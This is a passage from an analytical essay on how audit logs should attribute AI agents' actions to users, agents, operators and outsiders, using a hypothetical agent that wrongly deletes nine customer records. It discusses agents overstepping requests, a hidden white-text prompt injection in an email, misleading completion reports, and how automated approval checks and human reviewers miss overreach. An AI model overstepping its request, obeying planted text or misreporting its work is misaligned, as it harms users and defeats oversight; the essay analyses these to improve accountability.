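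AWS's distinction between AI-driven and human-initiated actions has a similar problem. AWS introduced two markers so that customers could set different permissions for each kind of action, such as letting an agent read files but not delete them. The markers show whether a call came through one of AWS's managed MCP servers. If Alice asks her assistant to delete a particular file and it does so through one of these servers, AWS treats the deletion as AI-driven. But if the assistant picks the file itself and deletes it with a shell command, AWS treats the deletion like any direct action by Alice.

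Even when a log names an agent, the name shows only whose credential was used. In Graeber's records, the client program that sent the email identified itself as PowerShell, a command-line tool. The three logs that Graeber combined do not show whether a language model ran the command or a person typed it using Agent001's credential.

The word "co-author" can also give the user too much credit or blame. Datadog labels an agent's event "Co-authored by user + agent", and GitHub lists Copilot as the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Programmers normally use "co-author" for someone who helped write the code, but on a commit by Copilot it may mean someone who typed a one-sentence request and did nothing else. Under the same convention, Alice would be a co-author of all 412 deletions. GitHub describes its `user` field more narrowly, as the person who initiated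 the event, which is easier to defend.

Datadog's `autonomous` label can hide a person's part in an action. Datadog says that its Bits Security Analyst always runs in this mode and has no delegating user, because no human takes part in its actions. But somebody may have enabled the agent or set the conditions that start it. If a company's nightly clean-up agent used the same label, the entry for record 20811 would contain no human name, even if a manager had written the rule that led to the deletion. To find the manager, the investigator would have to look for a record of who last changed the agent's settings.

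## Requested by the user or decided by the agent: where the line runs

An action can be both requested by the user and decided by the agent, so labels such as `autonomous` and `delegated-human` can't sort every action into one category or the other. The deletion of record 20811 belongs in both, because Alice requested a clean-up of duplicate customer records and the agent decided that 20811 was a duplicate.

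1. A request leaves things open. Alice's five words don't settle which records are duplicates, how alike two records must be to count, or what should happen to the extra one.
2. Somebody or something has to settle those points before the agent can act, because a call to `delete_record` needs a record number.
3. Settling an open point doesn't cancel the request. A decorator who chooses his own brush is still painting the room his customer asked him to paint.
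4. One action can therefore be both requested and decided. It can also be neither, if the company's own rule or an outsider's planted text picked out the record.

A critic could reject the third premise by defining "requested" strictly, so that it covers only actions the user spelled out. No action could then be both requested by the user and decided by the agent, but all 412 deletions would count as the agent's decisions, since Alice named no record. Under a loose definition, where everything the agent does on the task counts as requested, all 412 would count as Alice's requests. Both definitions put the 403 correct deletions and the nine mistakes in the same category, so the investigator learns nothing about the mistakes from either.

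### A working division

Six labels do better than two. They are a working division for reading logs, not a standard, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly instructed | The user's words identify the action and its object | Alice types "delete record 20811" |
| Necessary to what the user asked | The agent could not do the task without it | Reading the customer records to compare them |
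| Chosen by the agent among several means | The agent had another way to do the task | Deleting a duplicate instead of merging it |
| Produced by a standing instruction | An earlier rule called for the action, with no new request | Removing every customer who has not ordered for five years, as a manager once configured |
| Prompted by third-party text | Words that an outsider wrote, and the agent read, called for the action | Deleting a record because of a sentence planted in its notes field |
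| Outside or against the request | The task did not call for the action, or the user had ruled it out | Emailing the customer list to a stranger |

An action can carry more than one label. "Outside or against the request" describes how well an action fits the task, while the other labels describe where the action came from. A deletion that an outsider prompted will usually also be outside the request. It would be against the request if Alice had typed "don't delete anything yet".

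Whether a step was necessary or chosen depends on the tools the agent had. Suppose the host offered both `delete_record` and `merge_records`, and the agent chose to delete. Merging would have kept the orders from both records, so even a wrong match would have left some trace of the real customer. If the operator had supplied only `delete_record`, much of that choice would have been the operator's. The list of tools the host sent to the model is therefore evidence about who chose the method. Even with a single tool, the agent could have shown Alice its suspected duplicates and asked what to do, so an investigator should be slow to call an irreversible step "necessary".

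### One deletion under several descriptions

The nine mistakes are hard to label because they fit Alice's words under one description but not under another. Philosophers met the same difficulty in working out what a person does intentionally. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, argued that a single action can have many descriptions, and that a person may know they are doing it under some descriptions but not others. *Anscombe II*, a set of lecture notes by Holton, quotes an example in which a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. If asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he may answer that he didn't know he was. His single action is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

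The philosopher Donald Davidson used the example of someone who flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. In *Intention*, a chapter on Davidson's work, Ferrero explains that the two are the same action, but we cannot infer from "she flipped the switch intentionally" that she alerted the prowler intentionally. A true statement about intention can become false when one true description of the action is replaced with another.

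Anscombe and Davidson held that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others, and the same is true of whether an action was requested. Suppose record 31507 really was a duplicate. Its deletion fits Alice's words under the description "removing a duplicate", even though she had never heard of the record and would not say she had asked for its removal by number. Record 20811 was not a duplicate, so its deletion fits her words only as "a step in an attempt to clean up duplicates". She never asked for it under the description "deleting the only record of a real customer".

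Ferrero raises a related problem about failed actions. If someone flips a switch to light a room but the bulb has burnt out, she flips the switch intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that she lit the room intentionally, because she didn't light it. Similarly, the agent tried to remove a duplicate but removed a customer. An audit log should record the attempt separately from the result. If the agent's closing message was "removed 412 duplicate records" and the host copied that into its log, the log is wrong about nine of those records.

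An example from Anscombe illustrates this kind of error. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has. Alice's prompt is like the shopper's list, and an audit log should be like the detective's. The entry "duplicate removed" for record 20811 repeats wording from Alice's prompt that the writer should have checked against what actually happened.

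Anscombe's best-known example gives the investigator a method. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, and the water he is pumping will poison the people in a house. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out how repeated questions put the descriptions in order: he moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is refilling the house's water supply. The same questions work on record 20811, if the host's records contain the answers:

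- Why did the agent send the call? To delete record 20811.
- Why that record? It had the same name and postcode as another one.
- Why delete a matching record? To clean up duplicates.
- Why clean up duplicates? Alice asked for it.

Only the last two answers use Alice's words. The agent chose to match on name and postcode, and it chose to delete. This one deletion was therefore partly requested and partly decided by the agent, with the line falling where the descriptions stop using Alice's words.

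Some effects are known but not clearly intended. Anscombe imagines that the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By her test, that answer means he doesn't intend the poisoning, but she then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by stating it. For an agent, the equivalent would be deleting record 20811 after the database warned that it had an open order, while still giving clean-up as the purpose. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, suggests asking whether a person knew, or should have known, that a description was true of what they were doing. The investigator can at least check whether the warning reached the model before it sent the deletion call.

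The comparison with human action has limits. Anscombe identifies intentional actions partly through what people know about their own actions without observing themselves. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, doubts that this works even for people. Someone who falls over from dizziness may know without observing himself that he is falling, and why, but he doesn't fall intentionally, and a self-deceived person can act intentionally while being wrong about why. An investigator has still less reason to treat a model's explanation of itself as knowledge. Davidson's theory requires an attitude in favour of the action and a belief about it that together cause the action, and it is disputed whether a language model has either. The investigator can use the descriptions without settling that dispute, because she only has to find out who first used the word "duplicate" and where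 "20811" first came from.

### What a request authorises without saying so

Descriptions help to locate a choice, but they don't establish whether the agent had permission to make it. Lawyers have long dealt with that question for people who act on behalf of others. They call such a person an agent and the party they act for the principal. Here, "representative" means the human agent, to avoid confusion with software.

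The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines actual authority in section 2.01. A representative has it if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act that way, and that belief fits what the principal has conveyed to her. Section 2.02 extends this authority beyond the principal's literal words to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) calls authority "express" when it covers what the principal expressly directed, and "implied" when it covers the rest. Someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf without asking, but she may not sell a home, because no reasonable person would think the delivery required it.

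Implied authority covers both necessary steps and free choices. The driver has to buy petrol, but she picks the petrol station. This difference hardly matters if the only issue is whether she had permission, but it matters a great deal to an investigator who wants to know why she stopped at the most expensive station on the route. Similarly, a finding that Alice's request authorised a deletion would not establish who chose it.

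Section 2.02 also has a rule for vague instructions. If the representative knows what the principal means by a word, she can reasonably act on that meaning. Otherwise, she should read the words as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context and anything she has notice of. Whether "clean up" allowed deletion therefore depends on what information the agent had. If the operator's instructions included a company guide with directions for staff to merge duplicates, deletion looks unauthorised. If Alice had used "clean up" the week before and then specified deletion, and the agent could still see that conversation, deletion looks much more likely to have been authorised.

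An act can also exceed a person's authority because of something attached to it. In one of Open Casebook's exercises, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam has authority to sign a purchase contract for him, but not one with a clause that sends Paul's unrelated claims against the seller to arbitration. Alice's agent could make a similar error if deleting a genuine duplicate also erased a complaint file attached to it.

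Actual authority depends on reasonable belief, so a representative can make a mistake and still act within that authority. If two records shared a name, address, date of birth and phone number, a careful clerk might delete one and be wrong. If they shared only a name and postcode, she should have wondered whether they belonged to a father and son. Some of the nine mistakes could therefore be authorised and others not.

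Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Doing the job badly doesn't meet that test, so by this comparison all nine deletions were part of the clean-up. Sending the customer list to a stranger halfway through would look like an independent course of conduct.

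None of this law applies directly to software. Section 1.01 requires the representative to consent to the relationship, and Kleinberger (2011), in a text on agency law, writes that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. Section 7.07 depends on what the employee intended, which is hard to find in a program, and it isn't obvious who the "reasonable person in the agent's position" would be when the agent can get through 412 records in seven minutes. An investigator can borrow the law's questions about words, context and purpose, but the answers won't give her a legal verdict, and who pays for the lost records is a separate question.

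### Several sources for one action

So far the deletion has been split between Alice and her agent, but an action can have more than two sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service, in which an agent calls a tool named `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. The decision to cancel rests on a condition in the airline's policy about the number of passengers and on the user's confirmation. The reservation number comes from the user's original request. In the terms used here, a standing instruction and a confirmation account for the choice of tool, and an explicit instruction accounts for which reservation it was used on. A log with only one field for the source could not record all of this.

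Liu and colleagues therefore make the investigator's question part of the task. Each question is about one aspect of an action, and they define a source as any point in the visible history where a basis for that aspect first takes effect. Later steps that carry the basis forward, change it or apply it are intermediate evidence. If the investigator asks which policy governed the cancellation, the passenger condition is a source, and the steps that developed and confirmed the decision are intermediate evidence. A question about the reservation number would produce a different trace from the same conversation.

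The deletion of 20811 divides up in the same way:

| Part of the action | Source |
|---|---|
| That there should be a clean-up | Alice's prompt |
| That a match on name and postcode makes a duplicate | The agent |
| That the agent should delete and not merge | The agent |
| The number 20811 | A search result from the database |

Even with a precise question, people can disagree about the source. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,396 test questions, each meant to have exactly one source, and had human reviewers check the answers. Reviewers flagged 246 of them (17.6%). The paper attributes all of these flags to plausible alternative readings rather than clear errors, and the reviewers settled each case by discussion. Ordinary logs aren't selected for having a single source, so they will probably produce more disagreement.

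The two entries for "the agent" in the table also rest on weaker evidence than the other two. Liu and colleagues trace an action to the visible history, which they distinguish from its causes inside the model. The investigator can point to Alice's prompt and the search result, but she attributes the matching rule to the agent because she has found no instruction for it. That inference could be wrong if part of the conversation is missing. A habit of deleting instead of merging might come from how the developer trained the model, which no record of the conversation would show.

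### Four hard cases

The labels are easy to apply to one prompt that one person typed a few minutes earlier. Other arrangements put more strain on them.

Suppose that in August Alice told the agent to clean up duplicates every Sunday night. In September the company bought a competitor and imported its customers, many of whom had the same names as existing ones. The next run deleted 30 of them. Calling the deletions "requested" is partly accurate, because Alice asked for a weekly clean-up, but she made no request that night and couldn't have had these customers in mind. The source is a standing instruction, and the agent chose the records. Under the Restatement, what matters is the representative's authority at the time of the act, and section 3.09 ends that authority when circumstances arise that should reasonably lead the representative to conclude that the principal would no longer agree.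 The investigator therefore needs to know both what Alice typed in August and what the agent could have noticed in September. If the agent read a notice about the import before the run, the deletions are hard to defend as something Alice still wanted. If nobody had given the agent any sign of the change, the fault lies more with whoever left the schedule running.

In the second case, Alice shares the agent with her colleague Ben, who has told it to leave all northern customers alone until he finishes a review. Alice then asks for her clean-up, and the agent deletes a northern duplicate. Alice's request covers the deletion, but Ben's instruction forbids it. A log entry with `for=alice` would be accurate but would not show that Ben was involved. Under the Restatement, two people may jointly appoint one representative, who must deal fairly with both if she acts for them in a transaction between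 them. A representative must also follow lawful instructions from the principal and from anyone the principal has designated. If the company is the principal, it may have designated both Alice and Ben, and none of these rules ranks one colleague's instruction above the other's. If the operator configured an order of priority, that standing instruction settled the conflict. Otherwise the agent settled it, and its choice of whom to obey may matter more than its choice of which record to delete.

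An instruction hidden in an email looks simpler, because the outsider who wrote it has no authority over the agent. Suppose Alice asks the agent to summarise her inbox, and one message contains the line "delete record 20811" in white text on a white background. If the agent obeys, the deletion results from prompt injection and is not part of her request.

Text from outsiders isn't always an attack. If Alice had asked the agent to carry out customers' deletion requests, and a customer had written "please delete my record", Alice would have authorized the deletion and the email would only have identified the record. An email can also provide a fact without an instruction, as when a customer mentions that she has two accounts and the agent decides to delete one. Finding that the agent read an outsider's message before a deletion is therefore only a reason to look further. To tell these cases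 apart, an investigator needs both the text of the email and the request that led the agent to read it.

The last case reverses the usual roles. Alice asks the assistant how to remove duplicates, and it suggests a database command:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (
  SELECT MIN(id) FROM customers GROUP BY name, postcode
);
```

Alice pastes the agent's command into the database's own console and runs it. The command keeps the lowest-numbered record for each combination of name and postcode and deletes the others, including the record of a son who shares his father's name and address. The deletion is correctly logged under Alice's name, since this time no agent used her login. But the agent wrote the rule that selected the records, and a dual identity would not have recorded that because the agent never touched the database.

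Alice is like the man sawing Smith's plank. She knew she was running a command to remove duplicates, but may not have known it was deleting real customers. If she could read the command and saw what it would do to the father and son, the choice was hers as well as the agent's. If she couldn't read it, she was closer to just carrying out the agent's choice. The database's log doesn't show which was the case, or whether she pasted the command or wrote it herself. Only her conversation with the assistant would help answer those questions.

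### Whether a simple yes or no would do

An operator could fairly object that applying six labels separately to each part of each action is impractical. A busy agent may take thousands of actions a day, and its overseers need to know quickly which ones to worry about. The labels would be slow to fill in, and two members of staff might fill them in differently. The reviewers' disagreements in the airline researchers' test set support this objection. Liu and colleagues cite security research that already uses a simpler scheme, attributing each tool call either to the user's intent or to untrusted material the agent has read.

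Two categories make sense for a security filter, because it can only block a call or let it through. An investigator has more options, such as retraining Alice, changing the agent's tools, rewriting a standing instruction or looking for an attacker. If the log had a field called `requested`, a "yes" for record 20811 would lead her to Alice and a "no" would lead her to the agent's developer. Neither would lead her to the operator who gave the agent a deletion tool without asking for a safer matching rule.

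The operator can still have yes-or-no fields if each one asks something narrower:

- Did the user's words identify this record?
- Did the agent have another tool that could have done the job?
- Did a standing instruction call for this action?
- Had the agent read text from outside the company before it made the call?

In the version of the story where the agent had a merging tool, the answers for record 20811 are no, yes, no and yes. The last answer is yes because the notes fields contained customers' own messages. Software could fill in some of these fields without judging intent, for example by checking whether the record number appears in the prompt. The second and third questions are harder to automate because someone has to decide what counts as doing the job or as calling for the action. Staff could use the answers to choose cases for review, and an investigator could apply the finer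 labels only to those cases.

Logging several fields takes more work than logging one, and for some tasks it won't be worth it. An agent that books meeting rooms probably needs only a record of who it was working for, because a colleague can cancel a wrong booking in a few seconds. The extra fields are most worthwhile when the agent can delete records, send money or write to people outside the company.

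## Approvals and signed instructions as evidence of a human decision

When an agent can delete records, its operator often has it ask a person first. The log might then contain `approved_by=alice` next to the deletion of record 20811. A system could write that entry after any of four different events, so an investigator can't tell from the entry alone whether Alice decided to delete the record.

| Event | What the entry proves | Who picked record 20811 |
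|---|---|---|
| Consent to access: in August, Alice clicked "Allow" to connect the assistant to the database | She let the agent in | The agent |
| Consent to a class of actions: last week, she ticked "don't ask again" on a deletion | She accepted later deletions without seeing them | The agent |
| Consent to one action: the assistant showed her record 20811 beside its supposed twin, and she clicked "Delete" | She had a chance to refuse this deletion | The agent proposed it and Alice accepted |
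| Silence until a timeout: the assistant announced that it would go ahead in ten minutes unless she objected | Ten minutes passed without an objection | The agent |

Consent to a class of actions can cover much more than the person realised. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer, and users can write rules that let some commands run without a prompt. A rule allowing commands that start with `python` looks narrow but permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command and another 43% had rules like the Python one. An investigator who finds that a user's rule permitted a deletion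 therefore needs the text of the rule and the date it took effect.

Silence is even weaker evidence that a person made a decision. Alice may have read the notice and had no objection, or she may have been away. A log should give a timeout its own value, such as `no_objection`, and leave her name out of the approver field. A system can also treat silence as a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that stops when an automated check keeps blocking the agent's actions and there is no screen on which to ask a person.

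That automated check can also lead a log to record an action as "approved" when no person approved it. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. New Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used auto mode by default since 14 August 2026. An approval entry therefore has to show whether the approver was a person or a program.

### What an approval record needs

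TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which can show that someone approved an action, from a "decision trail", which also shows what the reviewer saw and what she accepted, rejected, edited or passed to someone else. For an agent's deletions, the record needs at least:

- the exact text and data on the person's screen, and whether she opened anything behind a link
- the action and its parameters, down to the record numbers
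- the time between the display and the click
- the alternatives she had, such as merging the records or refusing some of them
- whether the action the agent then carried out matched the one she approved

Suppose that at 09:04 the assistant displays "Remove 412 duplicate records?" with two buttons, and Alice clicks "Approve" without opening the list. A good record of this would look like:

```json
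{
  "approver": "alice",
  "approver_type": "human",
  "shown": "Remove 412 duplicate records?",
  "list_opened": false,
  "options": ["approve", "cancel"],
  "displayed_at": "09:04:10",
  "answered_at": "09:04:14",
  "action": "delete_record",
  "approved_list_hash": "9f2c41",
  "executed_list_hash": "9f2c41"
}
```

Alice decided that the clean-up should go ahead and accepted that it would affect 412 records, but it was the agent that concluded record 20811 was a duplicate. She saw that conclusion stated as a fact in the question. If the question had been worded "Delete 412 records that share a name and postcode with another record?", she might have thought of fathers and sons who share both. The two buttons also gave her no way to ask for a merge or to keep some of the records.

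Response times are better at ruling out a careful check than at proving one. She responded in four seconds, so she can't have checked the whole list, which would have taken about 34 minutes at five seconds a record. A 40-minute gap would be much weaker evidence that she had checked it, because she could have spent that time in a meeting.

Each hash is computed from the list of record numbers, so the two would differ if a single number changed. If the agent repeated its search after Alice clicked, one record could replace another while the total stayed at 412, and an investigator without the hashes could miss the substitution. Matching hashes show that the agent deleted the records on the list attached to her approval, even though she never looked at the list.

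Anthropic's engineers found that software has trouble judging how far an approval extends. When one user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is meant to block such actions because the user never identified the target. Anthropic tested the automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. One user, for example, had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but had not mentioned overwriting the project's history. An investigator could likewise mistake Alice's click for consent to an action she had not approved.

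### How people answer approval requests

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic gave a figure of 97% in August 2026. Such high rates could mean that hardly anyone reads the prompts. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, offers a similar rule of thumb in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: if people approve 99% of what an AI system proposes, the control is probably a rubber stamp.

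An approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer was careful. If 30 of 1,000 requests deserve a refusal, a careful reviewer refuses those 30, while a careless one who refuses 30 at random catches about one of them. Both have an approval rate of 97%. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were bad.

In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

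This is fairly strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests when they have to answer many of them. The exact figure may not carry over to ordinary work, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and someone protecting her own project might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. The decline over a session is probably the most useful finding for Alice's investigator. An approval record should include how many prompts the person had already answered, since a click on the sixtieth prompt deserves less weight than one on the first.

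Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval and 3% of its requests to run a single action. The gap suggests that the form of a request matters, and that an investigator should not apply one approval rate to every kind of prompt. It doesn't show that users examine plans for danger, because a plan may be easier to judge, or users may reject it simply because they want a different approach.

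Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model separately graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The flagged sessions are not typical of ordinary use, and the model may have graded some incorrectly. Still, the results show that a user can approve each step without having asked for what the agent did.

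Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in.

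If that is right, a log that records only approvals leaves out some of the clearest human decisions. An interruption shows that someone was present and wanted a change, though not always for safety reasons. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. The lack of an interruption has the same weakness as a timeout, because the log looks the same whether the user was watching contentedly or had left the room.

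### Signed instructions in payments

Payment companies have a strong reason to want better evidence, because when a customer disputes a purchase, someone else may have to cover the refund. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires the user's consent to be cryptographically signed before an agent can spend money. Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

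AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed instruction a mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate contains the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the same checkout, so nobody can attach a payment to a different checkout without detection.

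Suppose Alice asks a shopping agent for running shoes and stays to confirm the purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", such as a digital wallet.
3. The trusted surface displays them to Alice, confirms her identity, for example with a face scan, and signs them once she agrees.
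4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the provider of her payment details, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant receives the token and the Checkout Mandate, compares the mandate with the basket and takes the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The agent writes the draft, but once Alice has been shown it, the agent can't change what she sees before she signs. This improves on the assistant that asked about 412 duplicates, because that assistant controlled both the question and the list behind it.

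If Alice won't be there for the purchase, she approves "open" mandates that set limits instead of naming a final basket. One limit might be:

```json
{
  "type": "checkout.line_items",
  "items": [{
    "id": "running-shoes",
    "acceptable_items": [
      { "id": "RS-RED-6", "title": "Red, size 6" },
      { "id": "RS-BLUE-6", "title": "Blue, size 6" }
    ],
    "quantity": 1
  }]
}
```

The open mandates also identify the agent's cryptographic key, so another program can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable pair, it drafts "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its own key. The merchant checks the basket against Alice's limits before completing the sale.

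If the agent buys the blue pair, the signatures show fairly precisely who decided what. Alice accepted red or blue in size 6, and the agent picked blue. An ordinary log entry naming both Alice and the agent could not have shown this.

### What a dispute could establish

The mandates would help with some of Alice's possible complaints more than others.

| Alice's complaint | What the mandates could show | What they would leave open |
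|---|---|---|
| "I never agreed to these shoes", after a purchase she confirmed | A signed mandate for that pair at that price | Whether she read the screen |
| "I wanted the red ones", after a purchase in her absence | She had accepted either colour, and the agent picked blue | Whether she had asked for red in the chat |
| "I said no more than $100", after the agent spent $140 in her absence | Whether the open mandate had a $100 limit that someone failed to enforce | If it had no limit, whether the agent had left out one that she typed |

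The last complaint is the hardest to resolve because the agent drafts the mandate from its understanding of Alice's request, and AP2 doesn't cover how it reaches that understanding. AP2 does require the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants before she leaves. But if she is in a hurry and approves a draft with no price limit, her signature is evidence for the merchant, and only the chat would show that the agent had left something out. A signature makes an instruction hard to alter afterwards, but Alice may still read it no more carefully than she read the question about duplicates.

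The signature on a mandate may not be the user's own. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements. In one, the trusted surface holds a credential that an outside organisation, such as a bank, issued to the user. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after obtaining the user's consent, and the merchant trusts the provider to have done so. The sample open mandate in the documentation uses a key named `agent-provider-key-1`. If the user denies having consented, a signature made with the provider's key shows only that the provider vouched for that consent, and the provider may be a party to the dispute. An investigator should therefore find out whose key was used before treating the signature as the user's.

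The evidence may also be incomplete. To protect privacy, the agent reveals only the parts of an open mandate that a company needs to check. The merchant that sold the blue shoes might see that blue was acceptable but not that red was too, so its copy alone could suggest that Alice had asked for blue. Payment companies hold the Payment Mandate, which contains no list of items. AP2 gives rules for verifying the mandates and receipts together, but doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them, how to retrieve them or how to resolve a dispute.

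Mastercard developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google and also contributed it to FIDO. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes its aim as a shared record of the actions a user has approved. AP2 splits the evidence among different companies, while Mastercard emphasises a record that the whole payments industry can rely on. A shared record could spare an investigator from collecting the parts separately, but it would need some limit on who can see what Alice buys. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing both contributions, so the two are not really rivals. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has also released a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the companies in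 a card payment obtain information about what the consumer authorised.

AP2's designers say the same model could apply outside payments. For Alice's clean-up, an open mandate might allow the agent to delete only records that match on name, address and date of birth, up to 50 a day. If the database enforced those limits, it would block the agent from deleting a son's record that matched his father's only on name and postcode, and the agent would need Alice's approval again long before it had deleted 412 records.

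### Who takes the blame for an approval

A serious objection to all these records is that they can make an unfair system look fair. Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at the software company Basware, tells ITPro that employees with a long queue and little explanation will "just click through" and then take the blame for decisions the system had effectively already made. Alice's company could use `approved_by=alice` to shift blame to her in this way. The agent chose the matching rule and the operator designed a screen with two buttons, but the only person named in the log is Alice, who knew least about record 20811.

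Wilczek and others quoted in the article recommend reserving human review for cases that are unusual, consequential or hard to reverse, showing reviewers the evidence, and letting them refuse easily. Wilczek would hold employees responsible only for decisions they can actually make, and the executive who approved the agent's role responsible for its design. Most of the people quoted are company executives, and the article includes no test of whether their approach reduces errors. But the experiment with paid testers gives some support for asking less often, since refusals became rarer as the prompts accumulated.

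A detailed approval record can also protect the approver, which partly answers the objection. If the investigator can see the vague question, the unopened list and the lack of any option to merge, she has good reason to look at whoever designed the screen. It could also show that Alice was at fault, if the list was short and clear and she ignored an obvious mistake. However, the company would be storing how long its staff look at each screen, and a manager could use those times to monitor them.

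For the clean-up, the operator could let the agent delete the records that match on every field and send Alice only the doubtful ones. If there were 60 of those, each shown beside the record it may duplicate, she could spend 20 seconds on each and finish in 20 minutes. Her approval would then be decent evidence that she had judged those 60 pairs. She wouldn't have judged the other 352, so an investigator who found a mistake among them would trace it to the operator's decision to skip the human check.

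## What the audit record must contain, and who should write it

Different systems log Alice's prompt, her approval, the token exchange and the deletion of record 20811. An investigator can match the four log entries by time, but may match the wrong ones if Ben started his own clean-up at 09:03.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a set of records that refer to one another, so that an auditor can follow a task across several companies' systems. In one example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. When she asks for a refund, she needs linked records to work out which of the three agents went wrong.

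The architecture is still a proposal. The current text, an individual Internet-Draft dated 7 September 2026, expires on 11 March 2027. It replaces *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which the same two engineers published in May. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined on 6 July. A company can copy the current draft's structure today, but the format isn't finished because the field names are placeholders.

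### Four linked records for one deletion

Suppose the assistant found the supposed duplicates itself, asked Alice for approval and then handed the deletions to `dedupe-agent-02`. An interaction record captures what passes between a person and an agent, such as a prompt, a reply or a refusal. The draft has no sample of one, but with the fields that its other records share, Alice's prompt could look like this:

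```json
{
  "event_id": "int-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f3",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
  "type": "interaction",
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
  "content": "clean up duplicate customer records"
}
```

An authorization transition record captures a change in what the agent may do. Alice's click at 09:04 would produce one if the agent could only read records until then:

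```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f3",
  "parent_id": "int-002",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:04:14Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["records:read"] },
  "new_state": { "scope": ["records:read", "records:delete"] },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_approval" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" }
}
```

Its parent, `int-002`, would be a second interaction record, with the question "Remove 412 duplicate records?" and her answer. A delegation record then shows the assistant passing on part of its authority:

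```json
{
  "event_id": "del-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f3",
  "parent_id": "int-002",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:04:20Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "crm-agent-07" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "dedupe-agent-02" },
  "scope": ["records:delete"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-10-05T10:00:00Z" }
}
```

Finally, an action record captures the deletion:

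```json
{
  "event_id": "act-148",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f3",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:05:12Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "dedupe-agent-02" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
  "action": {
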